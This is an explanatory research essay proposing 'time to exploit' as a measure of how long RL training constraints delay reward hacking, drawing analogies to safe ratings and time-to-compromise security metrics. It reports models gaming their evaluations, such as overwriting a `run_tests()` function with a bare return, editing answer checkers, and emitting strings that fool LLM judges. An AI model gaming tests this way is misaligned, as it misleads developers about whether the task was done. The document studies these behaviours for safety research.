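# Time to exploit as a measure of how well training constraints resist reward hacking

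## Reward hacking, training constraints and the case for measuring delay

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training learns to earn a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers improve a language model by scoring its answers. Developers constrain the training to prevent it, either by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point or by discounting scores they have little reason to trust. Researchers usually judge such a constraint by whether hacking appeared in the runs that used it. Time to exploit instead measures how much training passes before hacking appears or takes over, and how much later that happens with the constraint than without it.

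### How a model learns to cheat on its tests

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers. For the purposes of training, the model is a probability distribution over answers, usually called the policy. In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of answers, or rollouts. An automatic procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better ones a little more probable and the worse ones a little less. The next step samples from the updated policy. Training never shows the model a correct answer, so it can only strengthen what the policy already produces now and then.

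Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of the policy's attempts, or rollouts, at the same prompt. It averages their scores and reinforces each rollout according to how far its score is above or below the average. If every rollout gets the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each training step samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems, 256 in all. A rollout earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3.0 if the code passes the problem's tests. The prompt names the function that runs the tests, `run_tests()`, and an answer can include its own definition of that function, which replaces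 the real one. If the new definition contains only a bare return statement, the code passes without being tested. An engineer could easily introduce this flaw by accident, by loading the tests before running the model's code.

GRPO can strongly reinforce such an answer. Suppose fifteen rollouts on a hard problem fail honestly and the sixteenth overwrites the tests. The failures score 0.5 each and the overwrite scores 3.5, for an average of about 0.69. The overwrite is 2.81 points above that average and each failure is 0.19 below it, so the update pushes the overwrite up fifteen times as hard as it pushes any single failure down. If the sixteenth rollout had also failed honestly, all the scores would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. A genuine solution would also have scored 3.5, so the score does not distinguish it from an overwrite.

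The same three researchers released a first version of this environment in December 2025. Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run they observed without a countermeasure, hacking rollouts outnumbered correct ones after roughly 80 to 100 steps. At evaluation, after 200 steps, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases it solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. The evaluation used other names for that function, so the model had learned something broader than one memorised string. Training on the same problems without the loophole left the hacking rate near zero, which suggests Qwen had not merely misread the prompt. Three runs is a small sample, but the 2026 paper repeats the baseline with ten random seeds, and the model hacked in all ten runs.

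*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which designers want to maximise but cannot access, from the proxy reward, which they train on instead. In the LeetCode example, the proxy reward comes from whichever `run_tests()` is in use, and the true reward comes from the original tests, which the researchers run separately to count hacks. An exploit is an output or strategy that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task.

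*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition of reward hacking exact with a number puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right and uses each of the original numbers once. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In ordinary training, the true reward is unavailable or impractical to compute, which is why much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from small puzzles and coding exercises.

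### Two families of constraint

The older and more common constraint is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and penalise the policy being trained for drifting away from it. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives the standard reason: a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. Developers hope that exploits are rare in the starting model's output, so that a policy that stays close to it will avoid them. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that some recent training recipes leave it out.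 Hacking can also occur with the penalty in place. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty with β at 0.001 in their ten baseline runs, and reward hacking occurred in all ten. That coefficient is small, and the result doesn't show what a larger one would have done.

Conservative objectives take into account how reliable the score is. In many training set-ups the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions are good for answers that resemble its training data but close to guesswork for others. A conservative objective lowers the value of outputs on which the estimate is uncertain or poorly supported by data, so that the policy no longer gains from outputs the reward model overrates by chance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method of this kind and compares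 it with KL penalties of various strengths. The conservative method avoided over-optimisation (a rising proxy reward with a falling true one) even far from the starting policy, while the KL penalty failed at shorter distances. The paper's explanation is that the region near the starting policy is not the same as the region where the reward model can be trusted. It is less clear how far this helps with a flaw like `run_tests()`, because a test harness is a program that returns "pass" without any estimate of uncertainty.

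### Rating a constraint by the delay it causes

Suppose a team trains with one of these constraints for 200 steps, at 256 rollouts a step, and sees no exploit in the 51,200 rollouts. If the policy produces an exploit once in a million rollouts, and training doesn't change that rate, about 95% of such runs will contain no exploit. Of runs ten times as long, about 40% will contain at least one. The clean result was therefore likely with or without the constraint, and shows only that no exploit appeared in 200 steps.

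*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a deliberate attempt to produce hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. The gap between the exploitable score and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from ordinary buggy code that passed weak tests, not from hacks. No run within the group's budget reached a high rate of hacking. Yet the smaller Qwen3-4B hacked within 100 steps when the loophole was `run_tests()`, so it would have been premature to call the Qwen3 family resistant.

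*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two similar cases, in which the reward favoured a polite closing tone or a rigid format but the model did not exploit the bias within the standard training time. Both habits were rare in their domains. The paper conjectures that the hacking would have emerged with much longer training, but nobody has yet run that training.

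Khalifa and colleagues varied the starting point of training rather than its duration. Six of their eight models never learned to hack when reinforcement learning began from the off-the-shelf version. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain hacks, and trained them again on the same task. This time Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates between 80% and 90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The loophole was present in both rounds, so the lack of hacking in the first reflected the models' habits more than the safety of the training.

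EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* explains why it is hard to certify a run directly by showing that the policy hacks so rarely that a hack is unlikely even across all of the run's completions. Many different texts amount to the same hack, so an estimate can miss the most likely ones. A precise estimate for one class of hack also leaves out classes that nobody thought of. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude below the measured rate.

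The proposal is to rate a training constraint by how long it delays the point at which reward hacking takes over, much as security engineers rate a safe by how long it resists a burglar with tools. A run that ends without a takeover then counts as a lower bound ("no takeover before step 200") rather than a pass. The idea has no single founding paper. The closest published statement is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which studies "whether and when" hacking will become dominant under a given budget. It measures t50, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Its 325 runs on LeetCode tasks, under 33 training recipes, show that the same starting model can reach t50 at very different times depending on the recipe, and that a higher initial rate of hacking does not always bring it sooner. The recipes varied in model size, problem order, number of rollouts and learning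 rate. None of these is a KL penalty or a conservative objective, so applying the measure to constraints goes beyond what the paper does.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's essay, describes the behaviour developers want as "metastable". It survives small disturbances but lies above a deeper optimum, which is to hack, like a ball in a hollow halfway down a hill. Safeguards raise the walls of the hollow without removing the valley below. If that picture is right, no safeguard of this sort holds forever, so it makes sense to compare safeguards by how long they last. The essay argues that the long-run outlook is poor because optimisation pressure keeps growing, but says the limit "may be very far away". The picture is an analogy, and the essay does not measure the strength of any safeguard.

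### Delay as mere slowness

Wong and colleagues judge their own interventions by whether hacking ever sets in, not by when. Because hacking can emerge earlier or later, they train until the behaviour has converged and count the share of runs that ended up hacking. On this view, a constraint that only delays hacking from step 90 to step 180 has no lasting benefit, because a longer run would still end in hacking.

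An older result supports this view. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as the proxy and a separate "gold" model in place of the true reward. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score that a policy had at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier along the same path, an effect that the paper calls "akin to early stopping". A developer could have had the same benefit without the penalty by ending the run sooner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, disagrees that the penalty only affects timing. It says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, though the policy may need more steps to get there.

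Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn anything, including the skills that training is meant to teach. Time to exploit, measured in steps, would also double, although the policy would be no more resistant to reward hacking per unit of learning. Any useful version of the measure has to exclude this kind of delay.

A long delay in a model that finds exploits by accident may also be a poor guide to the delay in a model that looks for them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, argues that hacks used to be accidental, and either simple or slow to learn, whereas recent models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and deliberately pursue a high score. If a policy looks for loopholes from the first step, a constraint has little search time to prolong.

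Two kinds of evidence would show whether a constraint resists reward hacking or only delays it. The simpler kind comes from training for longer. If the constraint only delays hacking, the share of runs with hacking should eventually catch up with the share in unconstrained training. Wong and colleagues tested a change of training data this way. They doubled the length of their runs on easier problems, and the hacking rates hardly changed. A KL penalty might not pass the same test.

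The other is to record how much honest skill the policy has gained by the time hacking takes over. If a constraint only slows training, constrained and unconstrained runs reach that point with the same skill, but at different steps. If it resists hacking, the policy learns more of the task first. Task learning and hacking can progress at different speeds, as they did in EleutherAI's runs, where reward rose much faster than hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, come close to the required comparison. They confine training updates to directions taken from a clean run, and report that this "delays shortcut exploitation" on mathematical problems and better preserves task performance. But hacking tends to erode honest performance, so a run in which it starts later will look better at the end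 even if the constraint only delayed hacking. A better test would compare the true reward at the moment of takeover with and without the constraint.

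## How security engineers measure resistance by attacker time and effort

A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood thirty minutes of attack by testers with tools. The rating comes from ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which also has a fifteen-minute class and separate classes for safes that resist cutting torches, or attacks on the body as well as the door. The minutes are "net working time", which, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, counts only the time a tool is touching the safe. A real burglary takes far longer because burglars pause and change tools.

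The European standard, EN 1143-1, also takes account of the tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces it. One unit of resistance is a minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. The coefficient is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes are likely to give the burglar away. The basic value reflects the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. For each attack the testers calculate:

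resistance = (total minutes of tool contact × highest coefficient among the tools used) + sum of the tools' basic values

Suppose a drill has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10 (both figures are invented). Ten minutes of drilling then gives 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 units. If that is the easiest way to make a hole big enough for an arm, the safe meets the grade II requirement of 50 units for such holes, but not the grade III requirement of 80.

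The standard counts a break-in as successful when a rigid block of a stated size passes through the hole. A round block is 125 mm across for partial access and 350 mm for complete access. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings, may try exploratory attacks, and must choose the tools and plan they expect to give the lowest resistance. They can abandon an attack once its resistance value exceeds that of an earlier one. The abandoned attack still counts as a test, although it gives only a lower bound on the resistance at that spot. The grade therefore ranks safes by their resistance to a well-informed attacker and does not predict how long a particular burglary will last.

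A barrier that resists attack for thirty minutes gives little protection in an empty building with no alarm. Engineers who protect sites such as nuclear plants therefore count only the delay that comes after the intruder has been detected, a rule set out in Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). If a fence takes five minutes to cut and the first sensor is on the door behind it, the fence gives the guards no extra time to respond.

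Winn Schwartau applied similar reasoning to computer networks in *Time Based Security* (1999), with the inequality P > D + R. P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defenders take to detect an attack, and R is how long they take to react. If a monitoring team takes two hours to notice an intrusion and three more to shut it out, the protection has to hold for more than five hours. P is hard to measure because a computer network can't be put through a timed physical break-in test.

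### Effort in place of time

In the early 1990s, official security ratings, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards built into a system. A higher level might well mean a more secure system, but nobody could work out from the level how the system would fare under attack. Reliability engineers had solved a similar problem with machines and software by describing the time to failure as a probability distribution. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) proposed treating security breaches the same way.

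Elapsed time is a poor measure of security because even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort an attacker spends, which can include money, hours, skill and experience. This effort also includes work done away from the target, such as practising on a different system.

Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. The security function, R(e) = P(E > e), is the probability that the system survives an effort of e. The hazard is h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E. The hazard is roughly the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds, given that all effort so far has failed.

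The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, which makes E exponentially distributed. A policy with the same one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit in every rollout would fit this assumption almost exactly. A human attacker might not, because she probably tries her most promising ideas first, so her chances fall over time. But she also learns about the system, which improves her chances. For example, if she has 1,000 equally likely passwords to try and never repeats one, her first guess has a 0.1% chance of success, and after 900 failures the next has a 1% chance. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but present this as a question for experiments.

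They leave open two other questions that matter for training. One is whether a breach is certain if the attacker's effort is unlimited. If it isn't, R(e) levels off above zero, and some systems are never breached. The other is whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large one. With independent attackers and a constant hazard, a hundred people working for an hour each are as likely to breach the system as one person working for a hundred hours. That seems doubtful if people get better with practice.

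### Experiments with student attackers

Littlewood and Brocklehurst then joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology to see whether anyone could collect such data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment. The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server, set up as the vendor recommended and in everyday use. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The regular administrator kept up his usual, fairly light monitoring. An experimenter coordinated the attacks and recorded what happened, and the students reported on their own activity.

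The researchers chose students of similar ability because they had no good way to express skill as an amount of effort. They also decided not to plant vulnerabilities, because doing so would have produced more breaches but perhaps unrealistic ones. Wong and colleagues did plant a flaw, the `run_tests()` loophole. A delay measured with a planted loophole shows how well a constraint resists exploitation of that loophole, but it is weaker evidence about unintended flaws.

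Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, use data from a later experiment to hypothesize that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and happen more by luck than by design. The chance of success is considerably higher in the standard attack phase, then falls again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to come up with something new.

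Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, found that the times between breaches in the standard phase were exponentially distributed. The breach rate in that phase was therefore about constant, and the standard tools of reliability engineering might apply. The finding does not cover the learning phase, so the average time between breaches would understate the wait for the first one. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, use Jonsson's experiments to put the average wait at about four hours for a team of two amateurs, though they are unsure whether that means four hours in total or four hours each. The data are thin and come from students attacking a university's computers, but they do measure people breaking into a real system.

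### A formula for time-to-compromise

McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how far a round of security fixes had reduced the risk to an industrial control system. They defined time-to-compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a component of the system. Because they had no attack data for the system, they built the estimate from three situations an attacker might be in.

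In the first, the attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known flaws. (In computer security an exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of a flaw.) The probability of this is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k the number of flaws in a public database, then 9,447. The formula assumes that exploits are spread evenly over flaws. The attack takes t₁ = 1 working day. The paper admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. It is twice the four hours in Jonsson's experiments, but shorter than the few days that another expert had suggested.

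In the second situation, the component has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready. She picks a flaw and tries to find or write an exploit for it. If that fails, she tries another flaw. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was then the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the release of code to exploit it. The expected time, t₂, is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of tries.

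In the third, the attacker can use none of the known flaws, so she has to wait for a new one or discover it herself. New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average, and she can use only a share s of them. The expected time is t₃ = (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days. The formula subtracts 0.5 because she starts, on average, midway between two discoveries.

The overall estimate weights each time by the probability of its situation:

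T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u·t₃

Here u = (1 − s)^v is the probability that the attacker can use none of the known flaws. The values of m and s depend on her skill. For a novice, m is 50 exploits, because a website called Metasploit offered 50 that were trivial to use. The paper assumes the numbers for more skilled attackers. To set s, an expert on the team judged that, of 20 flaws, a novice could use 3, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert attacker all 20.

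The calculation is shortest for an expert because she can use every flaw. This means u is zero and her first try always works, so t₂ is 5.8 days. Before the fixes, the most exposed component had 19 known flaws, so P₁ = 1 − e^(−19 × 450/9,447) ≈ 0.595 and T ≈ 0.595 × 1 + 0.405 × 5.8 ≈ 2.9 days. With 11 flaws after the fixes, P₁ drops to about 0.408 and T rises to about 3.8 days. The table lists the published estimates for all four skill levels.

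| Attacker | Exploits ready (m) | Share of flaws usable (s) | Days, 19 known flaws | Days, 11 known flaws | Days, no known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The novice figures look wrong. Putting the novice's inputs for 19 flaws into the paper's equations gives about 34 days, not the published 55.5. The text also gives the increase in time from the fixes as 13% to 30%, depending on skill, but the published novice figures work out to 43%.

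The paper's most useful result comes from the expert figures, which do follow from the equations. The fixes removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanner had found across the whole system, and 42% of those on the most exposed component, but they delayed an expert by less than a day. McQueen and colleagues compare this with two cruder measures. The fixes achieved nothing if a system counts as insecure while any known flaw remains, and a great deal if security is proportional to the number of flaws removed. The estimated delay falls between these extremes and depends on who is attacking. A developer who closes most of the loopholes in a set of training tasks may likewise gain little time if an easy one remains.

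### Later versions, and the attacker who gives up

Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, found several mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the formula and corrected it. According to Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022), in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, one of the errors is in the expected number of tries. That error would not affect the expert's figures, since an expert needs only one try. The new version, β-TTC, also replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It describes attacker skill with a β-distribution, which can take many shapes, so the population can be mostly novices with a few experts, or the reverse. It also uses published scores for how hard each vulnerability is to exploit.

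McQueen and colleagues' formula deals with one component at a time, but an intruder usually has to pass through several. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides a network into zones and models the attacker's route through them with Markov chains, in which the chance of each next move depends only on the attacker's current state. It adapts its model of the attacker from biologists' models of predators. Adding up the estimated time in each state gives a mean time-to-compromise for the whole system, which managers can use to compare how much time different security measures add for the money.

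A real attacker can also decide that the target isn't worth the trouble. TIM Review (2014) reports on a lecture by George Cybenko, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, about the QuERIES method, which accounts for this. The method simulates a probability distribution of how long a successful attack would take, then weighs the attacker's continuing costs against the value of the prize to find the best time to give up. Ideally, the defences make the attack so expensive that nobody starts it.

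An attacker's hazard, the chance of succeeding on a given day after failing on all the previous ones, determines when to give up. Suppose the prize is worth $100,000 and each day of work costs $1,000. Another day is worth the cost only if the chance of success that day is above 1%. An attacker with a constant 2% chance never has a reason to stop, but one whose chance starts at 5% and falls as the good ideas run out should give up when it drops below 1%.

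### Objections to the numbers

Researchers have tested few of these estimates against real attacks. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveys attempts made between 1981 and 2008 to measure security, and concludes that the validity of most methods is "still strikingly unclear". *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) still described measuring security as an open problem. McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated their estimates. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt evaluate their updated version by comparing it with earlier results, which shows whether the estimates agree with one another but is much weaker evidence that a real intruder would take that long.

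The inputs are even easier to criticize. McQueen and colleagues assumed the number of exploits that an intermediate attacker has ready, choosing one that fitted their idea of how skill grows rather than a count. Even the inputs with a source go out of date. By late 2021 Metasploit held 2,142 exploits of all kinds, and a public archive held more than 44,000. The figure of 5.8 days between the announcement of a flaw and working exploit code dates from 2004, and attackers have since become much faster.

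Attackers also share their tools, which undermines the idea of an average attacker working alone. One person may spend weeks writing an exploit, but once it is public, everyone else needs only the time to run it. The formula assumes that exploits are spread evenly over flaws, which its creators call incorrect. They suspect that attackers are far more likely to have some exploits than others, because those exploits target flaws found on many more systems.

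Hiring experts to attack the system avoids invented inputs, but TIM Review points out that such a test supports confidence only up to the amount spent on it. Criminals will spend more if the prize is larger. A test that ends without a breach gives a lower bound on the effort needed, as does a training run that ends without a takeover.

### Hours to defeat the safeguards of AI models

Some organisations already publish attacker times for AI models, although these concern people trying to misuse a finished model, not the training process. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A pass-or-fail test would have rated the two models the same, because the experts defeated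 the safeguards on both.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that over 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard, and none found a single method that defeated it across most of the test questions. The 3,000 hours are a lower bound, and they combine the work of many people who spent about 16 hours each on average. They are equivalent to 3,000 hours of one expert's work only if attackers do not improve with practice, an assumption that Littlewood and colleagues doubted.

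### What carries over to training

Training with GRPO is a search for higher reward, and it will find an exploit if the policy produces one often enough. This happens without an attacker who intends to overwrite a test function or picks out the task with the weakest tests. Researchers can measure how well training constraints resist this search, in some respects better than security engineers can measure resistance to attackers.

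Effort is easy to count in training because the number of rollouts and updates is on record. Olovsson and colleagues had to select similar students because an hour of one student's work might accomplish as much as three of another's. The experiment is also easy to repeat, since a training run can start again from the same saved weights with a new random seed, as Wong and colleagues did ten times. A student who has broken into a system cannot forget how she did it, and under EN 1143-1, testers may not attack a part of a safe that an earlier test has weakened. With enough training runs, a researcher can observe the distribution of the delay directly, whereas McQueen and colleagues had to assume the shape of their distributions.

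Researchers studying reward hacking can also see more of the breaches than security engineers can. Littlewood and colleagues imagine an observer who knows of every breach, including those that the system's owner and even the attacker miss. In an experiment with a known loophole, the true reward gives researchers nearly that view, though it helps less with exploits that it also fails to catch.

The security function applies to training with little change if training steps replace effort. R(200) is then the probability that a run gets through 200 steps without the event of interest, such as takeover. If some runs would never hack however long they trained, the curve levels off above zero. Wong and colleagues' preferred measure, the share of converged runs that ended up hacking, estimates one minus that final level. The dispute over whether to measure delay or eventual hacking is therefore partly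 about which part of the curve to read. A constraint that only slows training stretches the curve to the right, while one that prevents hacking in some runs also raises its final level.

In computer security, the measure most like time to exploit may be the number of guesses a particular cracking program needs to find a given password. Pendleton and colleagues describe this measure and count it among the few security metrics that researchers understand fairly well. As with time to exploit, the search is automatic and the effort can be counted. The number depends on the program, because different programs guess in different orders, so a careful defender tests a password against several. Time to exploit similarly depends on the model and the training recipe as well as on the constraint.

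Unlike a sensible password-cracking program, a policy often repeats failed attempts. Failed attempts at an exploit therefore don't bring the first success closer the way failed password guesses do, although honest training may happen to make the exploit more or less common. Once an exploit has earned a reward, each success makes the next more likely. Jonsson and Olovsson's constant hazard could describe the wait for the first successful exploit, but it would describe later ones poorly.

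A policy can also start with some of an attacker's advantages. The two resistant models that hacked heavily after Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned them were somewhat like novices who have downloaded someone else's exploit. Models that reason about how they will be scored are even more like a human attacker, because they can look for a loophole on purpose.

The economics of QuERIES apply less well to training. An optimiser doesn't compare the expense of searching with the value of the prize, and it keeps searching until the developers stop the run. A KL penalty does offset the reward, but its size depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not on the hours spent searching. The rule about detection still applies in one respect, because a delay is most useful to developers who check for exploits during the run.

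The biggest difference between testing a safe and measuring reward hacking is which event should stop the clock. One successful burglary can empty a safe, so the clock can stop there. In training, a single exploit among 256 rollouts does little damage by itself. The harm comes when reinforcement makes the exploit common, which may take many more steps or never happen. A constraint could delay that point by hundreds of steps without delaying the first exploit, and time to first exploit would not reflect this benefit.

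## What counts as an exploit, and which clock to use

The first exploit in a run can come long before takeover. Wong and colleagues' untrained model overwrote its tests, or tried to, often enough that the first step of 256 rollouts has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one such answer, and the first ten steps have a 90% chance. But hacks took some 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct answers.

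"Time to exploit" can therefore mean the delay before one of three events. First appearance is the first training step at which any rollout contains the exploit. Onset is the first step at which exploitation stays above a stated threshold, such as 5% of rollouts. Takeover is the step at which exploits reach half of the rollouts, which Deng and colleagues call t50.

A KL penalty, for example, can delay takeover without delaying first appearance, because the policy's distance from the reference policy is zero when training starts. The first batch of rollouts is the same with or without the penalty, and the next few are nearly the same. If an exploit is common enough to appear in those batches, even a strong penalty can hardly delay its first appearance. A rarer exploit might first appear after hundreds of updates, and by then the penalty could have delayed or hastened it, depending on whether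 honest training makes the exploit more or less common.

### Which outputs count

Khalifa and colleagues don't count an answer as a hack if it overwrites the tests but also solves the problem. Deng and colleagues do, because it shows intent to tamper, and they also count failed attempts. Wong and colleagues' trained model has a hacking rate of 79% under the first rule and 93% under the second. The broader rule can make the measured takeover earlier but never later.

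Deng and colleagues use a much stricter rule in their second environment, where the prompt shows a few example tests and code that passes only those earns full reward. To count as a hack, code must pass every visible example and fail every hidden test. They classify code that hard-codes the examples but happens to pass one hidden test as "other". A t50 of 100 steps therefore means different things in the two environments, although the threshold is one half in both.

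It also matters whether a study tracks one exploit or several. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer matched the reference. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 families of such strings more often, then tracked those families. In six runs, a second exploit passed the onset threshold after the first. In three of those runs, the second exploit passed it 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced the first by step 300. Anyone tracking only the first exploit could have mistaken its decline for a recovery.

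Their threshold was a rise of five percentage points above the starting level at two consecutive evaluations. Each evaluation used 200 outputs, so five points is only ten outputs. When they halved the threshold and required a single evaluation, the number of onsets in their 24 core runs rose from 9 to 12.

### Onset in CHERRL

Hacking that consists of a writing style is especially hard to date. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by planting a known bias. Its environment, CHERRL, trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (answering medical questions). One judge model scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one planted feature and gives a bonus to any answer that has it:

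proxy reward = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The clean score substitutes for the true reward. The four planted features are certain words, a warm or polite tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. With two datasets, that makes eight settings.

CHERRL dates onset from two signals, each averaged over five steps. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score. The other is the share of top-scoring outputs (a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. Onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. Combining three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gives twelve onset steps. CHERRL reports the most common of these, along with the earliest and the latest.

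| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset step | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
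| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – | – |

The choice of thresholds changes the measured onset by 14 steps or fewer in four of the six hacked runs, because hacking rose sharply in those runs. In the VerInstruct format run, where hacking rose gradually, it changes the onset by 142 steps, more than the entire delay in three of the other runs. In a case like this, a researcher who chose the thresholds after seeing the results could make a constraint look much better or worse.

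The clean score cancels out, so the reward gap equals α times the share of outputs that earn the bonus. With α at 0.5, the three gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of outputs. Onset in CHERRL can therefore come well before takeover. The rule also doesn't require the clean score to have stopped rising, so a policy could pass both thresholds while still getting better at the task.

The size of the bonus also affects the onset, partly because of how onset is defined. In the VerInstruct format setting, raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1.0 moved the onset from step 316 to 301 and then 262. But the shortcut reached a prevalence of 20% at about the same step each time (171, 171 and 169). The onset may have moved because a larger bonus makes a fixed gap threshold easier to reach. A gap of 0.08 requires 27% of outputs to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. For the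 same reason, a conservative objective that shrank the bonus could appear to delay onset even if the policy behaved the same. In the HealthBench word setting, a larger bonus did speed up the spread, and the shortcut reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80.

The paper separates discoverability, which is how soon the policy finds a bias, from exploitability, which is how fast hacking grows after onset. In five of the six hacked runs, the rate of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format run on VerInstruct, where the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B may have trouble producing the format. When asked outright for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of 300 attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. This is only one case, but it shows that onset alone is a poor guide to how soon a shortcut takes over.

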